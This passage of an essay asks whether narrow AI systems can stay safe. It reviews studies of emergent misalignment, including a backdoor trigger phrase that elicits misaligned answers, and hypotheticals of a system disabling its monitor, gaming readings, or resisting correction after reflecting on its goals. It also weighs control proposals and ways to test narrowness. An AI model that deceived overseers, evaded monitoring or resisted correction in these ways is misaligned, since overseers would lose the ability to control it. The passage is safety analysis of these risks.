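The evidence on persuasion mostly supports this objection. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies and found that giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Techniques based on psychology did less well, and tailoring the conversation to the individual never added more than about one point. A system that uses facts to persuade people on 707 political issues has to know something about each of them. More general training also helped, as each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added about 1.6 points to its effect.

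The small model's developers had already trained it on an enormous amount of general text, and the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o. Because the combined system was not narrow in its training or in what it represented, its success does not show that a persuader needs little knowledge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than human experts, and its researchers also got this result by instructing the AI to supply information.

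The objection is weaker for computer security. Programs follow exact rules, so a system could perhaps learn to find flaws from code alone, much as a chess engine learns from games. Such a system would lack the knowledge to deceive an engineer or choose a target for political effect, but it could still disable a program monitoring it. Even without knowing what electricity is for, it could do serious damage if it could reach a power grid's computers.

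Even if the objection is right about both domains, it doesn't show that every narrow system is safe. The water AI could do great harm without broad knowledge, and so could a system that controls automated weapons or makes something that can spread by itself. Whether the unrestricted reading holds for these systems depends on whether people can stop the harm in time.

The objection also makes the harm-only reading less reassuring. If a superhuman persuader has to be a general reasoner, a company that sets out to build a persuasion specialist will end up with a general reasoner. The harm-only reading would still be true, but it would give no assurance about that system.

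## Whether very high skill in one domain can stay narrow

Systems that become very good at tasks other than persuasion may also become general reasoners. Yudkowsky expects this for any task that is hard and important enough. If he is right, it matters less whether the sharp left turn argument covers narrow systems, because the most useful ones wouldn't stay narrow. Otherwise, developers could build a system that is better than every human at designing drugs or proving theorems but bad at everything else.

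### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky sets out his view in two items of his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In item 8, he argues that the methods training finds most easily for problems we want an AI to solve also work on problems we don't want it to solve. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because a car's colour makes no difference to steering or braking. Developers might train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability to drive them.

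Yudkowsky argues in item 11 that a system whose skill doesn't carry far beyond its training can't do the tasks that matter most. A Go program can lose a million games while it learns, but a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would cost too much. A system that builds it would have to rely on what it learned from cheaper and safer tasks. He has in mind a feat large enough to stop everybody else from building a dangerous AI. An AI that designed better heat pumps would be useful but fall far short of that.

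The two items can be wrong independently. Item 8 would be wrong if a system could become highly skilled at one hard task without getting better at others, and item 11 would be wrong if such a system could do something decisive. Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars is an easy case for him because driving either one is the same task. Chess and persuasion have very little in common, and most pairs of tasks fall somewhere between these extremes.

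Soares considers a proposal, which he attributes to the researcher Eric Drexler, to have many separate AI services each handle one part of a large problem. He expects that either the services would lack "the heart of intelligence" and achieve too little, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem. He doesn't argue for this in detail.

### The dispute over item 8

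In 2026 a forum writer called lc reassessed the list and concluded that item 8 had proved wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular kinds of task. When a company spends more on one skill, such as software development, that skill improves much faster than the others. lc grants that some of the gain spreads to other skills, but not enough to say that skills "readily" generalize. Companies could therefore train models for tasks that help with safety, such as checking records of other models' behaviour for signs of cheating.

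Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this misreads the claim, since Yudkowsky obviously knows that anyone can train an AI to be superb at chess and nothing else. On Habryka's reading, the difficulty begins when the AI has to do a useful amount of hard work, such as alignment research, because an AI that can do this will also be good at things its developers don't want it to do. He argued that specialized training takes a model only a little beyond the general state of the art in any one field, and that models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers.

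lc asked why companies don't simply train on mathematics, if gains spread so easily. Maths problems are cheap to generate, so the companies could save the billions they spend on other environments. Habryka answered that a model trained only on maths would overfit, meaning that it would learn the quirks of its training problems, and would then stop improving even at maths.

Another commenter agreed more with lc. The commenter had seen some chance that OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, would improve across the board, as earlier models did when companies trained them to follow instructions. The gains were narrower than that, so the commenter came to expect slightly slower AI progress. The commenter would add more maths training to make a current model better at maths, and Habryka agreed. He maintained that training explains the differences between models of the same generation, while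 each new generation improves at almost everything.

lc and Habryka disagree partly about which gains to count. Suppose a model's skill at a task is *c* + *d*, where *c* is a shared ability that helps with every task and *d* is specific to that task. A new generation of the model raises *c* by 20 points, and extra training on code then raises *d* for coding by 10, so coding improves by 30 points in total and legal work by 20. lc looks at the second stage, in which only coding improved. Habryka looks at both stages, in which law gained two thirds as much as coding. They could both be right about these numbers and still disagree about whether a developer could get the 30 points in coding without the 20 in law.

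### How far training gains spread

lc wanted to know what share of the gain from training on software goes to other tasks, and suspected that the companies had measured it. They rarely publish such figures, but academic researchers have measured the effect in smaller models. Most of them study reinforcement learning in which a program marks the model's answers.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 openly available models with the versions they had started from, before this kind of training. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which makes them small by the standards of leading systems. The researchers used 16 tests of maths, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. If test *t* has *N*ₜ problems, and training changes the model's accuracy on it from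 *A*ₜ to *A*′ₜ, the gain in a domain is

Σ *N*ₜ(*A*′ₜ − *A*ₜ) / Σ *N*ₜ,

with repeated attempts counting as extra problems. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

One way to compare such results with item 8 is to divide the gain outside the trained domain by the gain inside it. For Yudkowsky's cars this ratio would be about 1. For one of the maths-trained models it was 1.7/5.1, or about a third. For the average of all 18 it was negative.

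These models differed in many ways besides the subject of their training, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions. Training on maths or code improved performance on the other, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-intensive questions helped with maths and code, but transferred poorly between the knowledge-intensive subjects.

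Other experiments found more transfer. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that models trained on games remained poor at the games but improved at algebra and at a group of tasks called cognition. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on maths, science, logic or puzzles. Its score on a standard maths test rose by roughly 20 points whichever subject they chose, though puzzles helped least. Its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it trained on logic and puzzles.

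| Training | Change in the trained domain | Change elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various, average of 18 models | +2.9 points | −3.2 points | Hu and colleagues |
| Maths, one model with 1.5 billion parameters | +5.1 points | +1.7 points | Hu and colleagues |
| Code, one model with 7 billion parameters | +30.1 points | −23.3 points | Hu and colleagues |
| Games | Little improvement | +21.8% in algebra, +13.1% in cognition | *REASONING GYM* |
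| Science, logic or puzzles | Varies | About +20 points in maths | *When Domains Interact* |

Puzzles contain very little mathematics, so they can't have taught the model enough to gain 20 points. More likely, the model had already learned the maths in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and later training on almost anything made it better at using what it knew. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this. Training on other subjects improved results in maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, but did little for logic, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer. Even within maths and code, scores rose much less on the hardest tests than on the easy ones.

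Part of what transfers between domains is a way of working. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that after a model was trained to run code while solving maths problems, it also used the tool more, gave shorter answers and scored higher in physics, biology, business and philosophy. But habits can also interfere with each other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on maths improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at coding.

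These results count against the word "readily" in item 8, at least for this stage of training in models of this size. They are weaker evidence on whether a highly skilled system can be narrow, because every model was already general when the experiment began. A model that loses three points on legal questions after training on maths can still answer many of them. Gains in one domain may also spread further as companies train on more kinds of task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares this to early pretraining, when language models began to generalize only after developers moved from narrow collections of text to a broad range of text from the internet.

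How deep a skill becomes seems to depend heavily on whether a program can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) tentatively estimates that in March 2026 the best public models could complete half of easy-to-verify software projects of a length that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. For example, Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, almost entirely by itself. Models succeed nine times in ten only on much shorter projects. General models can therefore be far more skilled in some domains than in others, as lc's argument requires, but they remain general.

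### Mathematics and science

Yudkowsky conceded more about mathematics than item 8 suggests. In September 2021, he and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without becoming dangerous. Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems that another AI sets. He thought the prover could become far better than any human without acquiring goals about the outside world.

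Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what theorem proving involves will underestimate how much it shares with other tasks. Humans prove theorems and design cars with brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other humans. He argued that anyone who understood which mental habits people carry over from toolmaking to mathematics would find it more plausible that a theorem prover could learn to manipulate people.

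Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind different abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that somebody who had never heard of eyes, ears or the brain areas that serve them would probably assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Neither bias settles whether Ngo or Yudkowsky is right about mathematics, since that depends on the mechanisms themselves.

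He then described a prover that might stay narrow. It would memorize an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns by practising on its own proofs, and combine them with a very deep search, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He thought such a system might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous claim in number theory. The search would direct the work, as goals do in human mathematics, and he thought this could happen without the system reflecting on itself. He said he would switch to that line of research at once if a machine-readable proof could save the world.

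Yudkowsky worried more about an AI scientist than an AI mathematician, whatever the scientist's field. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a program can check a proof. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist must represent that world to some extent. And in most sciences somebody has to design experiments, which means planning actions to learn from the results. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would not need to do this planning. Yudkowsky thought such an AI would be more dangerous than an AI mathematician but perhaps less dangerous than an AI scientist that planned experiments.

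Ngo thought these abilities came in degrees. An AI could have a little skill at influencing the world, or a lot, depending on its training data. An AI trained to run experiments that last a few hours or days could be excellent at them and still lose track of what it was doing over a month, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory. Similarly, an AI that never needed to know it was an AI might never learn this.

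Yudkowsky doubted that the limits would hold. He recalled a language model that was trained to use about 380 words or word fragments of context and then coped with about 4,000. He also thought the underlying ability mattered more than how much an AI used it. In his analogy, a 16th-century society that could make one mRNA vaccine would already have nearly everything it needed to make a million. The analogy is fair if designing one small experiment takes the same ability as planning a long campaign, which Ngo disputes. The context example shows a model exceeding one limit about tenfold, but only by extending a skill it already had.

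### Whether hard research requires reflection

Soares has a more specific reason to think that a specialist in research would not stay narrow. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a long exchange about it between Soares and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They imagined a language model a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. After pretraining, its developers use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it imitate a particular alignment researcher, called Alice. Karnofsky chose this method because training an AI to copy a decent person, without rewarding it for results, seemed relatively safe.

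At first the model can predict Alice from simple patterns, such as her moving on to the next artificial neuron when she finishes examining one. But eventually she has examined thousands of neurons and must decide what to do with her findings, with no plan or precedent to guide her. Soares thinks a model can keep predicting her past this point only if it has picked up general habits of effective thought, such as building a picture of the whole problem, gaining resources that would help with almost anything, and removing obstacles. A model without these habits would wander, perhaps examining the first neuron again or writing at length about what it had done without getting closer to a result.

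One of these habits is reflection, or asking what one is trying to do and why. Soares thinks it's hard to separate "does my research plan serve my larger goals?" from "are these really my goals?" An AI that keeps asking may end up with goals that nobody chose. As in the Goodfire essay, the AI would tend to correct mistakes in its general habits but not mistakes in its aversion to doing terrible things. In terms of the six steps, doing the research would give the system new options and a reason to resist correction, even if its developers had wanted it to work on a single subject.

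Karnofsky disagrees with both parts of this. He suspects that a realistic amount of training could teach an AI to avoid obviously terrible actions, which is much less than teaching it everything people value. He also thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways and not especially reflective. His own experience of creative intellectual work doesn't match Soares's description, and he believes several machine learning researchers understand Soares's intuition and reject it, though he isn't confident of that. Soares put his confidence at about 85%, based mostly on working through imagined training runs, which Karnofsky found hard to check.

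A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gives an example of the habit. After spending several weeks trying to prove a mathematical statement, the commenter became convinced it was false, then asked what the statement had been for and how else to achieve that purpose. This is harmless in mathematics, but an AI that did the same with its main instructions would start looking for loopholes. The commenter still gives Soares's argument less weight than Soares does, because finding good ideas among a vast number of possible ones seems a bigger part of research than abandoning bad ones. Another commenter objects that top scientists don't seem to do much philosophical reflection and mostly aren't crazy.

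The example suggests that revising subgoals is different from revising the main goal, a distinction that Soares's argument tends to blur. A theorem prover has to drop a failed lemma and look for another way to complete the proof, but it doesn't need to reconsider whether to prove theorems. Soares could reply that the same habit, applied one level higher, would lead it to reconsider that too, and that nothing marks the level at which revision should stop. However, if a separate checking program fixes the main goal, that goal isn't part of what the prover can revise. An AI that pursues an open-ended instruction in words doesn't have this protection.

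The protein-designing AI that Byrnes considers is closer to a real narrow system. It looks for sequences that will fold into a given shape. Its developers want it to rethink that problem as inventively as it can, but they don't want it to be equally inventive about satisfying any drives that training gave it. Humans have been inventive in both ways. For example, someone who used to climb hills for the beautiful views may now enjoy the views in a video game instead. Byrnes thinks the protein designer is neither safe by default nor doomed. A designer that only searched through sequences with a fixed scoring program could be inventive only about the sequences.

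Karnofsky also said that Soares should change his mind if an AI made the main contribution to a respectable alignment paper while remaining silly in important ways and showing few signs of reflection. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. In the 2026 exchange about item 8, one participant cited AI systems that had discovered new ways to attack language models, and others that had studied how weak models can supervise strong ones. Another replied that these weren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Soares had predicted this kind of impasse because he and Karnofsky disagree about which research counts.

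### Specialists and general models

The record of AI before about 2020 mostly suggests that very high skill in one domain can stay narrow. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the fact that AI met several of its "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

AlphaFold extended that record to science. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that the system often predicted a protein's shape about as accurately as a laboratory could measure it. Its successor, AlphaFold 3 (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It still only predicts structure, and it did not gain the ability to plan an experiment or hold a conversation. AlphaFold is therefore a clear case of very high skill that stayed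 narrow. Its usefulness is also evidence against any broad claim that narrow systems can't matter, although item 11 concerns a much larger feat.

In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems have become more general as they have improved. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them. AlphaProof was less narrow than its task because it combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with general language models, which read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs within the contest's limit of four and a half hours per session.

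AlphaFold may have stayed narrow partly because it answers the same question about each new molecule, and its developers had many correct answers to train it on. Nobody can supply the correct answer to an open mathematical problem. An AI working on one would have to choose intermediate results to aim for and drop approaches that failed, which is closer to the research Soares describes. Developers can more easily keep a system narrow if they can turn its task into one repeated question with many examples.

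The contest results give some support to Habryka's view of how companies will get the strongest research systems in practice, but they don't show that breadth was necessary. A company can sell a general model for thousands of uses, so it has good reason to put most of its money and computing power into general models. A fair comparison would give a specialized prover the same resources. General models can also do things that save effort but aren't essential to the mathematics, such as reading old papers in ordinary language. A narrow prover might manage without these abilities if people did that work.

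### Narrow training of a general model

Developers who start with a general model are unlikely to make it narrow by training it further on a single task, because the losses that Hu and colleagues measured are far too small. Research has also found that narrow training can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples of one task. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice to users who had only said they were bored. Another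 model graded about 20% of the answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause of the change. Training on 6,000 examples of secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that neither extra training on code nor the flaws alone caused the change, and that it mattered that the assistant was apparently deceiving someone. Compared with the model that changed, a model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted many more of them but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions.

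In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the user's request included a particular phrase. The model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent. A developer who didn't know the phrase could test such a model on ordinary questions and find nothing wrong.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models learn the broad change rather than the narrow one. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. A model could satisfy that training by becoming harmful in general or only about medicine. To get the narrow version, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general harmfulness.

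They explained this by comparing the changes that each kind of training makes to the model's parameters. Each set of changes can be treated as a vector, whose length measures how far the training moved the model. For a given length, the broad change fitted the examples of bad advice better than the narrow one did, and it was more robust when the researchers added random noise. Training that improves the score in small steps will therefore tend to find the broad change first. One plausible reason is that the model already has the single idea "harmful", while "harmful, but only about medicine" requires it to combine that idea with a check of the subject.

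*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports evidence that fits this explanation. The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside a model that became stronger after harmful training. One of them was most active on text in which a morally dubious character speaks. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also largely reversed the broad shift.

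These experiments are strong evidence that misalignment can spread through a general model from a narrow source, but weaker evidence for the sharp left turn, because the training examples themselves were bad. The model generalized from them in a way its developers might not have expected, whereas Soares worries that good behaviour in training won't carry over. The model that learned good behaviour in the health domain suggests that the same mechanism can also help developers.

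They provide little evidence about narrow systems, because how far misalignment spreads depends on what the model had already learned. GPT-4o could connect flawed code with deceit, and deceit with tyranny, because its training data covered all of them. A chess engine trained on deliberately bad moves would play badly, but it would not start to advocate enslaving people. Misalignment could still spread within a narrow system's own domain. If faulty training data taught the water system to neglect one district, it might neglect every district with similar pipes.

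A code-writing system trained from scratch only on code would better test whether narrow training contains the effect. Its developers would have to prepare the data carefully, though, because ordinary code is full of comments, names and error messages that people wrote for each other. A system that learned to predict them would also learn something about people.

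## What follows for limiting AI systems to narrow domains

A city that wants an AI to run its water supply could require the company building it to provide a system whose knowledge is limited to water, a reliable way to switch the system off, or limits on what the system may do with the valves. Which of these matters most depends on whether the sharp left turn argument applies to narrow AI systems or only to general reasoners.

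### What each reading recommends

On the strict reading, narrowness removes this risk, so the city should demand a narrow system and good evidence that it is narrow. A narrow system could still make errors or be misused, and the city would still need the safeguards it needs for any machine that can break, such as engineers who can work the valves by hand.

On the harm-only reading, narrowness contains the damage but doesn't prevent it. The city should expect that the system may one day pursue the wrong goal skilfully, and make sure that people would notice and could stop it. The damage stays local only because the system can't interfere with whoever corrects it, so the means of correction should lie outside its domain. The system should have no data about its power switch, and inspectors should check taps in people's homes with instruments it never reads, so that it can't learn to keep those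 readings high.

On the unrestricted reading, a system's domain and power to act matter more than its breadth. A city that uses AI to control its water supply should work out how many people depend on the water, how quickly a mistake would hurt them and whether anyone could undo it. It could then have an engineer approve every large change, cap how far the flow may change in an hour, or divide the city among several unconnected systems. Even a mediocre AI would need many such limits if it controlled a dam's floodgates, whereas a chess engine needs none, however well it plays.

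Limits on power are useful on all three readings, since they also guard against ordinary errors. The readings differ over which systems a regulator can safely exempt. A regulator who accepted the strict reading could license any system that passed a test of narrowness. If the unrestricted reading is correct, that policy would approve the systems that most need attention. The maze agents that ran skilfully to the wrong place are already evidence against such an exemption, which would have to rest on the weaker claim that a narrow system's skill usually fails before its goal does.

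### Four proposals and what they limit

In a 2019 report, Drexler argued that AI could reach superhuman ability in every field without any single system becoming a general agent. Separate AI services would each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Improving AI is one of those tasks, so progress could speed up without any system redesigning itself.

Drexler limits each AI service's task but not its knowledge. A good translation service needs information about nearly everything people write about, so its task is narrow even though its training and internal representations are broad. This makes his services much easier to build than systems that are narrow in every respect. But a language-model agent used only for coding also combines a narrow task with broad knowledge, and the sharp left turn argument applies to it. Much of the safety therefore has to come from limits on how long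 a service runs and what it delivers. A service that works for an hour, hands over a drawing and stops has little chance to carry out a plan of its own.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that nobody should build systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence until their developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. Autonomy here means acting independently, generality means broad scope and adaptability, and intelligence means competence at cognitive tasks. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which does not have high levels of all three.

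A protein-structure predictor is competent but neither autonomous nor general. A self-driving car is competent and autonomous, and a general model that only answers questions is competent and general, but neither has all three properties. The rule is close to the harm-only reading, since it permits a competent and autonomous water AI as long as that AI is not general. It also lets developers choose which property to give up. Systems with a moderate amount of each property, such as the coding agent, are difficult cases because whether the rule permits them depends on where the thresholds are.

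*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping AI broad but removing its agency, the pursuit of goals by acting on the world. Its "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but not act. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could then use the probabilities to choose experiments, without needing an AI that has goals. Suppose a drug trial would succeed with probability 0.9 if one theory is true and 0.1 if a rival is true, while for a second trial those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The first trial would be far better at telling the theories apart.

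In the earlier notation, the Scientist AI is meant to be an *m* without a *g*, so training has no goal to leave open. Bengio and colleagues also want a training objective with a single best solution. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution and so make it safer. KataGo is a reason for caution, because its goal was fixed and it still rated its chances of winning as high in games it was about to lose. Bengio and colleagues try to guard against such overconfidence by training the system to estimate how reliable its own answers are.

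A prediction can also affect what it predicts. An AI that publicly predicts the winner of an election might change how people vote, and so could influence the world without taking an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system answer as if it did not exist, or had no effect on anything else.

They treat narrowness as one of several ways to make AI agents safer. Developers can restrict an agent's knowledge to one domain, restrict its actions, stop it from planning far ahead, or have a trustworthy AI check its proposed actions. The water AI could have all four limits. It might learn only from data about water, control valves but not prices, plan no more than a day ahead, and submit each setting to a Scientist AI that blocks any that has more than a tiny chance of leaving a district dry.

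The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, combines several kinds of limit but has not become law. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and doesn't mention breadth. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar for the first definition. It covered systems that match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so.

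The bill would ban superintelligence and also any system with even one "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that could lead to superintelligence, according to Reason's critical opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The six characteristics listed in the bill include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

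A narrow system can have any of these five traits. The ban could cover a biological design tool that only makes viruses deadlier, or a program that only breaks into computers. The list therefore fits the unrestricted reading better than the others. But the water AI has none of the five traits, and it could still leave half a city without water. The list also risks covering harmless systems. A poker program deceives its human opponents when it bluffs, but regulators would presumably want to leave it alone.

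Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. It also points out that, by the sponsors' description, today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research, so the bill would outlaw today's leading AI systems. The complaint about scope is fair, since "could lead to" might cover a lot. But waiting for harm is a poor rule if Soares is right that there will be little warning. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. That would restrict one domain, and it makes sense even on the harm-only reading, because a narrow system that improves AI could produce a general reasoner.

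The table applies each proposal to the water AI and to a superhuman system that answers questions on any subject but does nothing else. The judgements about the bill are rough, since courts and regulators would have to interpret it.

| Proposal | What it limits | The water AI | A superhuman question-answerer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Each system's task, time and resources | Allowed, as one service | Allowed, as one service |
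| Aguirre's rule | Autonomy, generality and intelligence in combination | Allowed, because it isn't general | Allowed, if it has little autonomy |
| Scientist AI | Agency | Allowed if a trustworthy AI checks its actions | This is what the proposal recommends |
| The US bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | Probably allowed | Probably banned |

The last column contains a real disagreement. Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI partly as a tool for AI research, which is the first precursor on the bill's list. A system that answered questions better than people in most domains would also meet the bill's first definition of superintelligence. People who think the danger comes from agency will see the bill as banning the remedy, while those who doubt that such a system would stay free of goals, or that its users would refrain from giving it any, will prefer the ban.

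### If other developers build general systems

In item 5 of his 2022 list, Yudkowsky grants that developers can build an AI system too weak to be dangerous, but objects that this doesn't stop another company from building a dangerous one six months later. In item 7, he adds that nobody has found an action that a weak, safe system could carry out and that would be powerful enough to stop everyone else, and he sees no reason why one should exist. He illustrates the scale of action he has in mind with destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, though he says he wouldn't actually advocate it.

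Both items are about power, so on the unrestricted reading, a narrow system does not escape them if it is extremely powerful in its own domain. A narrow system that could disable every AI laboratory in the world could do enormous harm if its goal were slightly wrong, and its developers would have to get that goal right the first time they used it.

One reply is that governments, rather than the narrow system, could stop dangerous projects. Aguirre's rule and the US bill both work this way. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in item 4. He argues that restraint by the leading developers only gains time, because computing hardware is widespread and methods keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups would become able to build the same systems. He thinks only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the time limit.

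Delay is still useful if people use the time well, but it requires cooperation between countries. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. The prospects for cooperation are uncertain. Roll Call reports that President Trump, speaking at the United Nations the week the sponsors released their text, repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Casar, some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

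Narrow systems might also help without stopping everyone from building general ones. If they can deliver new medicines, the public gives up less under a ban on general systems, and governments may find the ban easier to keep. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A trustworthy checker could make other developers' agents safer, but only if those developers chose to install it. Yudkowsky would answer, correctly, that none of this prevents a determined group from building a general system. The disagreement is over whether a plan has to prevent that with one decisive act, or whether several partial measures can lower the chance enough to matter.

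Commercial pressure makes the partial measures harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading AI companies increasingly focus on generalist agents, meant to plan and act across almost every task humans can do. A general model can earn back its costs in many markets, while a specialist has only one. Law can change these incentives, though. Aguirre's rule would give companies a reason to specialize, because a system that gave up generality could keep high skill and autonomy. The list of precursors gives them much less reason to specialize in biology or computer security, because a single forbidden trait is enough to ban any model, whether specialist or general.

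### Narrow tools joined together

Suppose a company has three AI systems, one that designs proteins, one that finds flaws in software, and one that writes persuasive letters. Each might count as narrow by any reasonable test. If the company then connects all three to a general language model that decides which to use and when, the combined system can pursue a goal across biology, computing and human relations. The combined system is a general reasoner because the language model can reason across domains, and it is more capable than the language model alone because it has specialist skills that the model lacks.

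Joining tools doesn't always have this effect. A fixed program could send every new protein design from one tool to a second tool that checks it for toxicity, and then to a chemist. This system does more than either tool alone, but it can't work out a new way to use them. The effect depends on whether anything in the combination can choose its own intermediate steps in unfamiliar situations. A regulator therefore has to examine the assembled system, including whatever decides the order of the steps, and do so again whenever somebody connects a new part.

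The Scientist AI could be used in the same way, even though it never acts itself. Somebody could ask it which purchase would most probably double their money by Friday, make the purchase, report the result and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps all day. The program would need no intelligence, because the Scientist AI would supply the understanding and the user would supply the goal. Because a person would have written the goal down, it would be less likely to have drifted in training, but it might still be a bad goal or a careless statement of a good one.

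Drexler's later work suggests separating the roles, so that some models propose plans, others criticize them, and people choose which plan to carry out. This preserves much of the benefit of combining tools, and makes a flaw in one model less likely to spread to the whole system. Soares's objection to the original idea still applies, because either people work out how the pieces fit together, which is slow, or some component does it and becomes the general reasoner that the design was meant to avoid. People may accept the delay for a new medicine, but they would be under more pressure to remove themselves from the defence of a computer network, where an attack can be over in seconds.

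Checking each action separately has a related weakness. Ordering a common chemical, renting a laboratory and asking a supplier about delivery times are each harmless, so a checker that judged them one by one might approve them all and miss the harm they could do together. To catch this, it would have to examine the whole plan and predict its consequences, which is why Bengio and colleagues want a checker that understands the world broadly.

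### Testing whether a system is narrow

The obvious test is to give the system tasks outside its domain. Suppose testers draw 300 such tasks at random and the system fails all of them. If it could do 1% of outside tasks, it would have only a 5% chance of failing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%. But if there are 10,000 outside tasks worth worrying about, the system might still be able to do nearly a hundred of them. Failure at easy tasks is also weak evidence about whether the system can do hard ones.

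Testers can do better by looking for the specific abilities a catastrophe would require. For the water AI, they might check whether its behaviour changes when engineers are on duty, or whether it does anything to make a shutdown less likely. They could learn more from a few dozen well-chosen tests of this kind than from thousands of questions about poetry and law.

A test of current skill also misses adaptability. Testers could measure this by giving the system manuals, a simulator and a fixed amount of practice in a new domain, then recording how quickly it improved. They could compare it with a new network that had no training on water. If the water AI learned to run an electricity grid no faster than the new network, its knowledge of water would not have prepared it for other work. The phrase about easy modification in Sanders and Casar's summary suggests a test like this, though somebody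 would have to define "easily".

Testers could also record the system's internal activity while engineers are working and while they are away, then train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell the two sets of recordings apart. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the internal activity carries some information related to the engineers, but the system may not be representing people. Engineers mostly work on weekdays, when water use is also different, so the probe may have detected only the day of the week. If the probe fails, the information could still be there in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

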